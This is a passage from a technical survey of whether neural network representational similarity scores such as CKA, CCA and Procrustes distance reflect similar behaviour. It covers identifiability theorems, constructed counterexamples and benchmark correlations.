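| General linear solutions | Nothing | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | The size of the overall map, $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$ | Almost arbitrary |
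| Minimum representation-norm solutions | Hidden activations and readout weights, $\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Depends only on the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | All the weights, $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | Depends only on the training data |

General and least-squares solutions differ only on directions that never appear in the training inputs, so their hidden layers can vary in the same ways on the training data. Braun and colleagues call a representation task-agnostic if its Gram matrix depends on which weights the network has, and task-specific if the training data determine the Gram matrix. Task-specific hidden layers can still differ by a rotation or reflection, but this doesn't affect CKA or Procrustes distance.

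They illustrate the difference with 16 items in a hierarchy. A pea, for example, is a living thing, a plant and a vegetable. The inputs are random vectors, and the network must output each item's place in the hierarchy. In one general solution, the hidden activations formed the shape of an elephant, and their Gram matrix was unrelated to the hierarchy. In the minimum representation-norm solution, items that were close in the hierarchy had similar activations. The minimum weight-norm solution reflected both the hierarchy and the random inputs.

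Even two task-specific networks that compute the same function can have a CKA below 1. Suppose the task is to return the input, and the training inputs have one direction with a singular value of 10 and a hundred directions with a singular value of 1. In the hidden layer, the squared singular value for the first direction is 100 in a minimum weight-norm solution and 10 in a minimum representation-norm solution. For the other directions, it is 1 in both. The CKA between the two solutions is 0.77. They would have the same Gram matrix if the inputs varied equally in all directions.

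### Random walks among solutions

Braun and colleagues simulated random walks to see what this means for common comparisons. Each step changes the weights a little but ends at a solution of the same class, so the network's outputs on the training inputs never change. They compared pairs of walks whose networks had learned the same function with pairs whose networks had learned different functions.

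Linear predictivity was only slightly higher on average when the networks computed the same function, and it depended more on the class of solution. For networks with different functions, predictions were best when the predicting network was a least-squares solution and worst when it was a minimum weight-norm solution. For networks with the same function, predictions were worst when a task-specific layer was used to predict a task-agnostic one. Task-agnostic layers contain task-irrelevant variation that task-specific layers lack, so they can predict more and are harder to predict.

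The RSA correlation rose and fell unpredictably during the walks whenever one of the layers was task-agnostic, whether or not the networks' functions matched. It stayed constant between two task-specific layers, but it was below 1 if the layers belonged to different classes, even when the networks had the same function.

The simulations were small, with four training inputs, six input coordinates and two outputs. Four inputs have only six pairwise distances, so the correlation between two sets of these distances can vary widely. And if a layer's activations on the four inputs are linearly independent, they can perfectly predict any other layer's activations on those inputs. The sizes of these effects therefore don't generalize to larger networks, but the freedom of the Gram matrix does, because it follows from the theorems and doesn't depend on the number of inputs in the simulation.

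In another simulation, a linear readout was fitted to the hidden layer at the start of a walk and never refitted. Its error rose quickly, although the network's own outputs hadn't changed. Neuroscientists have observed a similar drift in animals, whose neural responses to a familiar stimulus can change over time while their behaviour stays stable.

### Elephants in a digit classifier

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions of nonlinear networks, but Braun and colleagues show that these networks have similar freedom. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. The neurons were ReLUs, which output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. They then changed the weights until the activations on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted label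 of every training image to stay the same.

The two versions therefore agree on every training label, but not necessarily on the probabilities or on new images. To cover outputs as well as labels, Braun and colleagues used changes that preserve the outputs exactly:

- Multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.
- Add neurons with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, as in the first example above.
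- Duplicate neurons and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.
- Change the weights on input directions that never vary in the data. This preserves the outputs only on inputs that don't vary in those directions either.

With changes of this kind alone, they could turn a task-specific Gram matrix into a task-agnostic one.

### Would training find such solutions?

One objection is that researchers built all these networks deliberately, and that ordinary training would rarely produce them. Qian and Pehlevan provide some evidence for this. They trained 40 recurrent networks, which process their inputs step by step, to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other. The networks had different seeds and initial weights of very different sizes, but all learned essentially the same solution, and their activations predicted one another almost perfectly.

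There are also theoretical reasons to expect this. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that a sufficiently hard task has few minimal solutions. They define a task as harder if it forces a layer to use more of its neurons. They prove that under certain conditions, even the individual neurons of two such solutions must correspond. Their assumptions rule out idle neurons, but in ReLU networks a neuron can still be ten times as strong in one network as in the other, the difference that gave the stretched networks a CKA of 0.02.

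Braun and colleagues accept that real networks often have task-specific representations, and ask what advantage might favour them. Better generalisation can't be the reason in a two-layer linear network. The error on new data depends only on the overall map $W_2W_1$, which leaves the hidden layer free. The same is true of robustness to noise in the inputs. If the noise is independent in each input coordinate with variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss is

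$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Least-squares solutions minimise this, and their hidden layers can be task-agnostic.

Noise in the weights has a different effect. If the noise in each layer is suitably scaled and there are $P$ training inputs, the expected loss is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\|W_1X\|_F^2 + \|W_2\|_F^2 + \text{constant}\right).$$

Errors in the second layer's weights change the output more when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the first layer's weights change it more when the second layer's weights are large. Only minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the loss under these errors, and they are task-specific. The three networks in the example have the same overall map and are equally robust to input noise, but the sum of the two norms is 6 for the plain network and about 203 for each stretched one.

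Braun and colleagues found much the same behavior in eight digit classifiers they trained, applying each of the four output-preserving changes to them. Without noise, none of the changes raised the test error. Rescaling neurons, duplicating them or adding neurons with zero outgoing weight made the networks more sensitive to noise in the weights. Duplication did the least harm, because the noise in the two copies partly averages out. Only the change to unused input directions made the networks more sensitive to noise in the inputs.

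On this reply, then, the objection is partly right. Networks that must tolerate errors in their weights, or whose training favours small weights, are likely to have task-specific representations. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises large weights, and in a two-layer linear network it favours minimum weight-norm solutions. Braun and colleagues stress that this bias comes from particular training methods, so knowing that two networks compute the same function isn't enough to assume that their representations match, without some reason to think that the bias was present. The theorems cover only linear networks, and the support for nonlinear ones comes from experiments on MNIST.

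Gradient descent can also find other solutions if the training goal changes. When Qian and Pehlevan penalised similarity to the reference network, the new networks still learned to add up the correct signal. The ordinary networks stored the running total by settling at a point along a line of stable states, while the penalised ones used oscillating activity that never settled. Across the study's three tasks, some of the alternative networks did better than the ordinary ones under difficult or out-of-distribution conditions, so networks that had learned the same task still differed in their outputs under those conditions.

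## When close outputs guarantee close representations

In the linear networks of the previous section, the hidden layers could change almost arbitrarily without changing the outputs. The last representation in a classifier or language model is much more constrained. If two of these networks give the same probabilities for every label, then under fairly mild conditions one network's last representation must be a linear transformation of the other's. This property is called identifiability because the outputs identify the representation up to a known set of transformations.

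### The identifiability theorem

Most classifiers and language models turn an input $x$ into an embedding $f(x)$, a list of $m$ numbers. Each label $y$ (for a language model, each possible next token) has a vector $g(y)$ of the same length in the final layer's weights. The inner product $f(x)^\top g(y)$ is the label's logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\left(f(x)^\top g(y')\right)}.$$

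Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, showed that the embeddings in a large family of such models are identifiable up to a linear transformation. The proof is short. Choose a reference label $y_0$ and write $\tilde g(y) = g(y)-g(y_0)$. Dividing one probability by another removes the sum in the denominator, so

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)} = f(x)^\top\tilde g(y).$$

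Now choose $m$ other labels and make their vectors $\tilde g(y)$ the columns of a square matrix $L$. Let $f'$, $g'$ and $L'$ belong to a second network with the same probabilities. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$ for every input, and if $L$ is invertible,

$$f(x) = A f'(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}L'^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every input. The label vectors have to match too, with $\tilde g(y) = A^{-\top}\tilde g'(y)$.

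The theorem requires a diversity condition, under which the embeddings and the label differences $\tilde g(y)$ each span all $m$ dimensions. The span of the label differences makes it possible to choose an invertible $L$, and the span of the embeddings ensures that $A$ is invertible. The two networks must also have the same labels and the same $m$, but everything before the embedding can differ, including the architecture.

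Diversity requires more labels than dimensions. GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions, so it easily meets this requirement, but many image classifiers don't. The CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned earlier has 64 neurons in its last hidden layer but only ten labels, which give at most nine independent differences. The argument above covers only the nine directions that affect the probabilities, and activations along the other 55 can take any values.

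Even when the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee that every similarity score will be high. Given enough inputs, mean CCA must be 1, because it ignores invertible linear maps. CKA can still be low, because $A$ may stretch some directions much more than others.

### Earlier layers

The theorem covers only the embeddings and the label vectors. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend it to earlier layers in a weaker form. They consider two networks that have both reached the best possible loss on unlimited data and therefore give the same outputs. They prove that representations at an earlier layer match up to a rotation, reflection or shift, with an error of at most

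$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\,\Delta.$$

Here $L$ measures how much the later layers distort distances. They may stretch or shrink the distance between nearby activations by a factor of at most $1+L$. The other two constants don't depend on the network.

This condition is demanding because of the square root, which equals 0.14 if the later layers change distances by up to 1% and 0.46 if they change them by up to 10%. In the stretched linear networks from the previous section, the second layer shrank one coordinate tenfold, so $L$ is 9 and the square root is about 9.9. The bound is too weak to rule out their very different hidden layers. There is no finite bound if the later layers give nearby but different activations the same output, as classifiers do whenever they discard a detail that doesn't affect the label.

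Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure. They point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. In their experiments with small autoencoders (networks trained to reconstruct their input), regularisation affected the match between retrained copies as the theory predicts. Their theorem therefore gives a reason to expect similar hidden layers in some networks, but someone comparing two downloaded models usually can't check whether it applies.

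### Why nearly equal probabilities are not enough

Two separately trained networks almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Whether nearly equal probabilities imply nearly linearly related embeddings depends on how one measures the difference between the probabilities.

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_i P_i\ln(P_i/Q_i)$, measured in nats. Minimising the standard cross-entropy loss in training is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the distribution of the data to the network's probabilities. But the KL divergence gives very little weight to labels to which both networks assign low probability.

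Suppose one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 and another gives it 0.99999, and the only other label is "dog". The KL divergence from the first to the second is about 0.004 nats. With two labels, only the difference between their logits affects the probabilities, and this difference is 6.9 in the first network and 11.5 in the second. The second network gives "dog" a probability a hundred times smaller, but this hardly affects the KL divergence because both probabilities are small.

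A difference in confidence on one photograph doesn't show that the embeddings aren't linearly related, so consider four equally large groups of photographs.

| Group | "Cat" probability, network 1 | Logit difference | "Cat" probability, network 2 | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, indoors | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.999 | 6.9 |
| Cats, outdoors | 0.999 | 6.9 | 0.99999 | 11.5 |
| Dogs, indoors | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.001 | −6.9 |
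| Dogs, outdoors | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.00001 | −11.5 |

If the embeddings are one-dimensional, the first network gives indoor and outdoor cats the same embedding, while the second gives them different ones, so no linear map can turn the first network's embeddings into the second's. Yet the average KL divergence between the networks' outputs is only 0.002 nats, and they always predict the same label. The embeddings are still strongly correlated, at 0.97, but with more labels and dimensions they can be almost completely dissimilar.

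In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that networks with close outputs can have embeddings that no linear map relates, by constructing pairs of such networks. In a two-dimensional example, the first network's label vectors all have the same length and point in different directions, and each input's embedding points closest to the vector for its correct label. The second network uses the same vectors but assigns them to the labels in a different order around the circle. An invertible linear map of the plane can preserve or reverse the order of directions around the circle but can't shuffle it, so for some orders no linear map relates the two sets of embeddings.

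When the vectors are long, both networks give nearly all the probability to the correct label. They rank the other labels differently, but those labels have almost no probability. As Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18 in a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001. Two networks can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the best possible training loss without having similar embeddings, at least when each input has a single correct label.

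Clusters were also arranged differently in two CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with two-dimensional embeddings. Truck images lay between automobiles and ships in one network, and between automobiles and horses in the other. The networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean CCA was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, so their probabilities weren't close. This pair shows that rearranged clusters can occur in practice, but not that networks with nearly equal outputs can have different embeddings.

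Such rearrangements are also unusually easy in two dimensions. In nine or more dimensions, ten label vectors can all be equally far apart, and then changing their order only rotates or reflects them. Language models have many more tokens than dimensions, so some tokens must be closer together than others, and changing their order can again do more than rotate or reflect them.

### Distance between logits

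If KL divergence fails because it ignores unlikely labels, a measure that counts all labels equally might work. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use the average squared difference between the networks' logits. Let $u(x)$ be the list of logits for input $x$, shifted so that they sum to zero. Then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|u(x)-u'(x)\|^2.$$

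They prove that a small logit distance guarantees a high mean CCA between the embeddings:

$$\text{mean CCA} \;\ge\; 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}.$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the $m$-th largest variance of the first network's logits along their principal directions. The embeddings have $m$ dimensions, so the logits vary along at most $m$ of these directions, and $\mu_m$ is the smallest of those $m$ variances. In the cat and dog example, the squared logit distance is 5.3 and $\mu_m$ is 23.9, which guarantees a mean CCA of at least 0.78, compared with a true value of 0.97.

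The KL divergence can also give a guarantee if the probabilities can't be too small. A lower limit on the probabilities of one network is enough for a weak bound. A stronger bound holds if every probability in both networks is at least some number $\tau$. In that case,

$$2\,d_{\text{KL}} \;\le\; d_{\text{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\ln\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}}.$$

In the example, $\tau$ is 0.00001, and the upper limit on the squared logit distance is about 96,000, compared with the true value of 5.3. This limit is too loose to usefully constrain mean CCA. With $k$ labels, $\tau$ can't exceed $1/k$, so it must be tiny for language models. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\tau$ can't be much improved, and that Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same problem. Inferring similar embeddings from similar outputs therefore requires the logits or log-probabilities of all the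 labels.

Mean CCA considers embeddings and label vectors separately, although the identifiability theorem ties them together. The 2026 paper therefore also defines a dissimilarity $d_{\text{rep}}$ that respects this tie. For each choice of reference label and $m$ other labels, one computes the matrix $A$ from the label vectors and measures the average squared distance between $f(x)$ and $Af'(x)$. Averaging over all choices gives $d_{\text{rep}}^2$, which is zero exactly when the networks give the same probabilities. The bound is

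$$d_{\text{rep}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2m}{k-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}},$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices $L$. Every such matrix must be invertible, which is a stronger requirement than diversity. The first factor is harmless, at about 0.2 for 50,000 labels and 1,000 dimensions. But $\sigma_{\min}$ is a minimum over every possible choice of labels, and a language model has an astronomical number of choices. A single choice with nearly dependent label vectors would make the bound very loose.

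A third result is that if a linear probe can read a concept from the first network's embeddings, the best linear probe on the second network's embeddings has a KL error of at most $\tfrac12\|R\|^2 d_{\text{logit}}^2$, where $R$ expresses the original probe's weights as a combination of the label vectors. This guarantee is strong for concepts along directions where the label vectors differ a lot, but weak for concepts along directions that barely affect the logits.

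### Students that copy only the likely labels

Nielsen and colleagues tested their results with distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised KL divergence, as is standard, and others minimised the squared logit distance. They used an artificial dataset with seven labels, CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird images with 33 classes. Each SUB image is also labelled with one of 33 attributes, such as crest colour, and the SUB teacher learned both the classes and the attributes. The results are averages over five teachers with five students each.

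| Dataset | What the student minimised | Accuracy on labels | Mean CCA with teacher | Accuracy of an attribute probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 | – |
| Artificial | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 | – |
| SUB | KL divergence | 93% | 0.42 | 6% |
| SUB | Logit distance | 92% | 0.99 | 72% |

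The SUB students were almost equally accurate, and slightly more accurate than their teacher (91%). Yet a probe for the attributes, which scored 92% on the teacher, was barely better than guessing (3%) on the students trained with KL divergence. Someone who had found the crest-colour direction in the teacher would have found almost no match for it in these students.

However, the experiment doesn't compare students that are equally close to the teacher in KL divergence, as the theory calls for. On the artificial data and SUB, students trained on logit distance ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, so the other students had less similar embeddings partly because they had copied the teacher's probabilities less well. The experiment does show that the choice of training goal matters a great deal. Nielsen and colleagues haven't tested language models, and they warn that copying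 the logits of unlikely labels may mean copying noise.

Ordinary training may well avoid the worst cases that the constructed pairs show are possible. Roeder and colleagues found that embeddings from separate training runs came closer to being linearly related as the models and datasets grew. In experiments on artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) also found that wider networks learned more similar embeddings. KL divergence can't explain this, so they suspect something else in training favours similar solutions.

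### Hard tasks and minimal networks

One candidate is task difficulty. Contravariance Theory, by Yamins and Nayebi, holds that hard tasks leave room for few minimal solutions. It defines two layers as weakly aligned if a linear map plus a shift turns one into the other, and as strongly aligned if their individual neurons match up to order and rescaling.

The first main theorem shows that weak alignment at two consecutive layers can force strong alignment, which sounds like a much stricter condition. A ReLU neuron's output has a kink where its input crosses zero, and this kink carries over to the next layer's response. Suppose one linear map relates the two networks before the ReLUs, and another relates them at the next layer. Linear maps that lose no information can't remove a kink or move it to different inputs, so both networks must have kinks at the same inputs. Each neuron that causes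 a kink in one network then has a counterpart in the other whose input crosses zero at the same points, which makes the two neurons rescaled copies of each other.

The argument works only for used neurons, meaning those whose input crosses zero on the data and whose output affects the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a layer by the smallest number of used neurons that can solve it. If a layer has 100 neurons and the task needs at least 60, at least 60% of the neurons must have a match.

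The second main theorem applies to minimal networks, in which no neuron in a layer duplicates what others do. If two such networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, then their neurons match at the layer before, and so on towards the input. The exceptions form a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour them, but they leave the question open.

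This is the strongest claim in the literature about what matching outputs imply, but the theorem assumes that the networks are already aligned at the last layer. Equal accuracy doesn't guarantee that, since equally accurate networks can disagree on many inputs, and neither does a small KL divergence, as the clock-hand networks show. Another version of the theorem covers imperfect alignment, but the mismatch can grow by some factor at each layer going backwards. If it doubled each time, it would be 32 times as large after five layers. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated these factors for any real architecture.

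Nobody has established how close trained networks are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that large models probably use a substantial share of their neurons, since adding capacity keeps improving performance. They suggest testing this with pruning experiments. In transformers, the theory predicts matching neurons inside the blocks but not in the residual stream, the running sum to which each block adds its result. The residual stream can be weakly aligned, but its individual coordinates have no special role.

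### Why CKA can stay low

Neither kind of alignment forces CKA to be high. Suppose two layers contain the same two neurons, which are uncorrelated and equally active. One layer has ten copies of the first neuron, the other has ten copies of the second, and the next layer divides the outgoing weights accordingly. Every distinct neuron has an exact match, and the outputs are identical, but linear CKA is

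$$\frac{10\times1+1\times10}{10^2+1^2} = 0.20.$$

Minimality would rule out the copies, but not multiplying a single ReLU neuron's activations by $\sqrt{10}$ (about 3.2), which has the same effect on the Gram matrix as ten copies.

Yamins and Nayebi propose separating a layer's Gram matrix into a core that the task determines and a remainder that comes from copies and scaling. Removing the remainder extends their theory to CKA. They also prove that nearly perfect CKA guarantees a good match after rotation and rescaling, and therefore approximate weak alignment, although weak alignment doesn't guarantee high CKA.

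### From representations back to outputs

The identifiability theorem also shows that, for similar representations to give similar outputs, the embeddings must be related by some matrix $A$ and the label vectors by the matching $A^{-\top}$. A score that compares only embeddings does not test the second condition.

Comparing the embeddings and the label vectors separately can miss differences in the networks' outputs. Doubling every embedding while leaving the label vectors alone keeps mean CCA at 1 for both sets, but it changes a probability of 0.88 in a two-label network to 0.98. Reversing the sign of every embedding also keeps mean CCA at 1 for both, but it makes the most likely label the least likely.

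This may seem to contradict Almudévar and Ortega, who argue that representational similarity implies functional similarity. Their proof is correct for what they mean by these terms. They call two layers $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ representationally similar if they contain the same information about the input $X$:

$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1) = I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2) = 0.$$

For any property $Y$ that the input determines, such as whether a photograph shows a cat, any information about $Y$ that the second layer added to the first would also be new information about the input. By assumption, the second layer adds none. The two layers therefore contain the same information about $Y$, which is the paper's definition of functional similarity.

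The argument also works for limited readouts, such as linear ones, under two conditions. Each layer must be perfectly predictable from the other by a map of the permitted kind, and such a map followed by a permitted readout must also be a permitted readout. Linear maps and linear classifiers meet the second condition. When both conditions hold, one can fit a readout to one layer and use it on the other by applying the map first.

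This argument doesn't use the networks' own readouts, so it holds even for the cat-and-dog networks with swapped labels, whose fixed readouts never agree.

The proof also requires perfect similarity, and a nearly perfect score isn't always enough. Layer B in the earlier three-neuron example reproduces 98% of the variance in layer A, and layer A reproduces all of layer B, yet only layer A contains the label. This problem may be less common in real networks. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, scoring each pair by how much of one layer's variance a fitted map could reproduce from the other. They then fed each layer through a fitted map into the other network's late layers. As the score approached 1, the share of pairs that kept over 95% of the original accuracy also approached 1, though many pairs with low scores kept that much accuracy too.

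These results apply to scores based on reconstruction. CKA closely tracked one such score across the fully connected networks in the study ($R^2$ of 0.94), but Almudévar and Ortega describe it only as an empirical stand-in, so their theorem gives no guarantee based on a high CKA.

The framework of Harvey and colleagues, which treats CKA as the average agreement between linear readouts fitted to random targets, helps to explain how much a high CKA can miss. In their framework, a readout with weights $w$ pays a penalty of

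$$\frac{a}{M}\|Xw\|^2 + b\,\|w\|^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of inputs. CKA uses only the second term and CCA only the first. A method called GULP uses both, with $a=1$ and $b=\lambda$.

How much layers A and B agree depends on which readouts are considered, as varying the penalty $\lambda$ on large weights shows. Their normalised agreement is 0.58 when the penalty is almost zero, 0.81 when $\lambda$ is 0.25, and 0.9999 when the penalty dominates.

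The average also depends on the targets. If $K_X$ and $K_Y$ are the layers' Gram matrices after adjusting for the penalty, and $K_z$ is the average of $zz^\top$ over the targets $z$, then the average agreement before normalising is

$$\operatorname{Tr}(K_XK_zK_Y).$$

CKA sets $K_z$ to the identity matrix, but another choice can give more weight to the distinctions of interest. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for the worst agreement over all targets of a fixed size. This minimum is never above zero, even when a layer is compared with itself, because the centered layers can't predict a target that is the same for every input. The worst case is therefore useful only within a set of targets that someone might want to predict.

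The Procrustes guarantee described earlier is also about the average over fitted readouts, so it doesn't limit how differently the two networks' own readouts use those layers.

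## How well the scores predict behaviour in trained networks

Constructed networks show that a similarity score can fail to reflect how similar two networks' outputs are, and theorems give conditions under which this cannot happen. To test how closely scores and behaviour are related in networks that people actually train, researchers collect a set of trained networks, compute a similarity score and a difference in behaviour for each pair, and check whether the pairs with lower scores also behave more differently.

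### Testing a score against behaviour

Suppose we have four networks, which form six pairs, with these invented results.

| Pair | CKA | Rank (most similar first) | Disagreement rate | Rank (lowest first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.90 | 2 | 9% | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.85 | 3 | 7% | 2 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.70 | 4 | 18% | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.65 | 5 | 24% | 6 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.60 | 6 | 20% | 5 |

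Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders match. If $\delta$ is the difference between a pair's two ranks and $n$ is the number of pairs,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum\delta^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

which is 0.89 here. It is 1 if the orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and negative if pairs with higher scores tend to behave more differently.

Kendall's $\tau$ summarises the same comparison and is easier to interpret. There are 15 ways to pick two of the six pairs, and in 13 of them the pair with the lower CKA also has the higher disagreement rate. $\tau$ is the share of these comparisons that CKA orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, which is 13/15 − 2/15 = 11/15, or 0.73. A score with a given $\tau$ orders a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of such comparisons correctly, while guessing would get half right.

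Much of the agreement in the table comes from network 4, which differs from the other three in both its activations and its outputs. Without it, only three pairs remain and $\rho$ falls to 0.5. A single outlier can also inflate the correlation in larger sets. If one of ten networks trained badly and its nine pairs come last in both rankings, the rank correlation over all 45 pairs will be about 0.48, even when scores and behaviour are unrelated among the other nine networks. Any correlation above about 0.29 would be significant under a standard test, but that test assumes the 45 pairs are independent, and they aren't because each network appears in nine of them.

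### Probes, damaged layers and unfamiliar sentences

Ding and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2021, but they compared each representation only with the most accurate one, rather than comparing all pairs. For each representation, they recorded its distance from this reference and the gap in accuracy. A weak network would make a poor reference because another weak network may have the same accuracy but make quite different mistakes.

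The table shows the rank correlations between distance and accuracy gap. The correlations for HANS, the other stress tests and the corrupted images are averages over layers.

| What varied | Accuracy measured on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer of BERT | Sentiment probe | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Seed of BERT and number of deleted components | Sentiment probe | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
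| Fine-tuning seed of BERT | HANS, where the shared-words shortcut fails | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Both seeds of a smaller BERT | Stress test with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Both seeds of a smaller BERT | Stress test with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Seed and layer of an image classifier | CIFAR-100 probe | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Seed of an image classifier | Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.06 | – |

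The 0.91 for CKA in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because probe accuracy in BERT depends strongly on depth. Any score that falls steadily as two layers get further apart will do well, even if it can't tell two networks apart at the same layer.

Deleting more components both lowers the probe's accuracy and moves the layer further from the reference, so this test has a similar built-in trend. Comparing this damage with ordinary variation between seeds is harder. CKA detected the damage to BERT's last layer only once 97% of the components were gone and the probe's accuracy had fallen to 63%. Procrustes distance detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%, and PWCCA at about 55%, when accuracy was 75%. This matches the second row, where CKA does worst.

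HANS provides a more useful test because it compares whole models on inputs that were not used to compute the scores. Ding and colleagues took the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT, whose HANS results vary widely, and computed the scores from ordinary MNLI sentences. All three scores correlated with how far a copy's HANS accuracy was from the reference's, with $\tau$ values of 0.40 for Procrustes, 0.33 for CKA and 0.41 for PWCCA. This means that, for two copies, the scores correctly indicated which was closer to the reference in HANS accuracy about 70% of the time for Procrustes, 66% for CKA and 71% for PWCCA. Scores computed from ordinary sentences therefore gave some evidence of a difference that ordinary test accuracy did not show, but not enough to rely on for a single pair.

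Ding and colleagues checked whether the scores really differed by resampling the 100 models 2,000 times, choosing a new reference each time. In the last five layers, PWCCA did significantly better than Procrustes, which did significantly better than CKA. The differences were less consistent in the earlier layers.

On the stress test with numbers, the same calculation gives between 51% and 54%, hardly better than guessing. Results were equally poor for 100 image classifiers tested on 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Correlations for Procrustes ranged from −0.23 to 0.17 across individual corruptions. Ding and colleagues suggest this is because accuracy varied less on these tests than on HANS, or because variation from pretraining and fine-tuning together is harder to account for.

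PWCCA couldn't be computed for the image classifiers because their layers had more neurons than there were images. According to *ReSi*, Hayne and colleagues (2024) extended this line of work to such high-dimensional layers in convolutional networks.

A gap in accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how differently two models behave, since equally accurate models can disagree on many inputs. A score that rated two such models as very dissimilar would do worse on this test, even though it had detected a real difference in their outputs. The correlations in the table therefore don't show how well the scores track disagreement.

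### Twenty-four scores and ten seeds

*ReSi* avoids this problem by measuring disagreement directly. The benchmark covers 24 scores, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs, such as citation networks. Two of its six tests compare the scores with the networks' outputs. For each combination of architecture and dataset, these tests take ten networks that differ only in training seed. They then compute Spearman's correlation, over pairs of networks, between each score and three measures of behaviour, which are the difference in accuracy, the disagreement rate and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence.

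The table gives the median correlation for three of the scores across the combinations in each domain. A positive correlation means that pairs with more similar representations behaved more alike. Jaccard similarity is a variant of nearest-neighbour overlap.

| Difference in behaviour | Score | Graphs (10 combinations) | Language (6) | Images (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Linear CKA | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
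| | Procrustes distance | −0.03 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| | Jaccard similarity | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Disagreement rate | Linear CKA | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| | Procrustes distance | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| | Jaccard similarity | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Linear CKA | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| | Procrustes distance | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| | Jaccard similarity | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

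For graphs and images, the scores barely predicted differences in accuracy. They predicted disagreement somewhat better, and the divergence between probabilities usually better still, but most of the medians were below 0.4. More similar networks therefore typically had only a weak tendency to give more similar outputs.

The correlations also vary widely around their medians. For a large vision transformer, the correlation between Jaccard similarity and Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.92 on CIFAR-100 and −0.30 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, most other scores did about as well, with 0.89 for CKA and 0.88 for Procrustes, and CKA also had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in accuracy. These high correlations may arise because some of the ten networks trained much worse than the others, a difference that would affect almost any score.

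No score is consistently best. Across all six tests, CKA ranks first of 24 scores for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. For readers interested mainly in differences in outputs, *ReSi* recommends Jaccard similarity for images, distance correlation for language and RSA for graphs. Distance correlation resembles CKA but uses the distances between inputs instead of their inner products.

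PWCCA, the best score on HANS, did badly on another set of BERT models with the same design and training task. *ReSi* also fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, but started each copy from a different pretrained model. At the last layer, PWCCA's correlation with the disagreement rate on MNLI was −0.37, so the pairs it rated as more similar disagreed more often.

Preprocessing the matrices can change how well a score predicts behaviour. In the benchmark, the correlation between Procrustes distance and Jensen-Shannon divergence for one graph network was 0.63 when each matrix was divided by its Frobenius norm and −0.18 when it was not.

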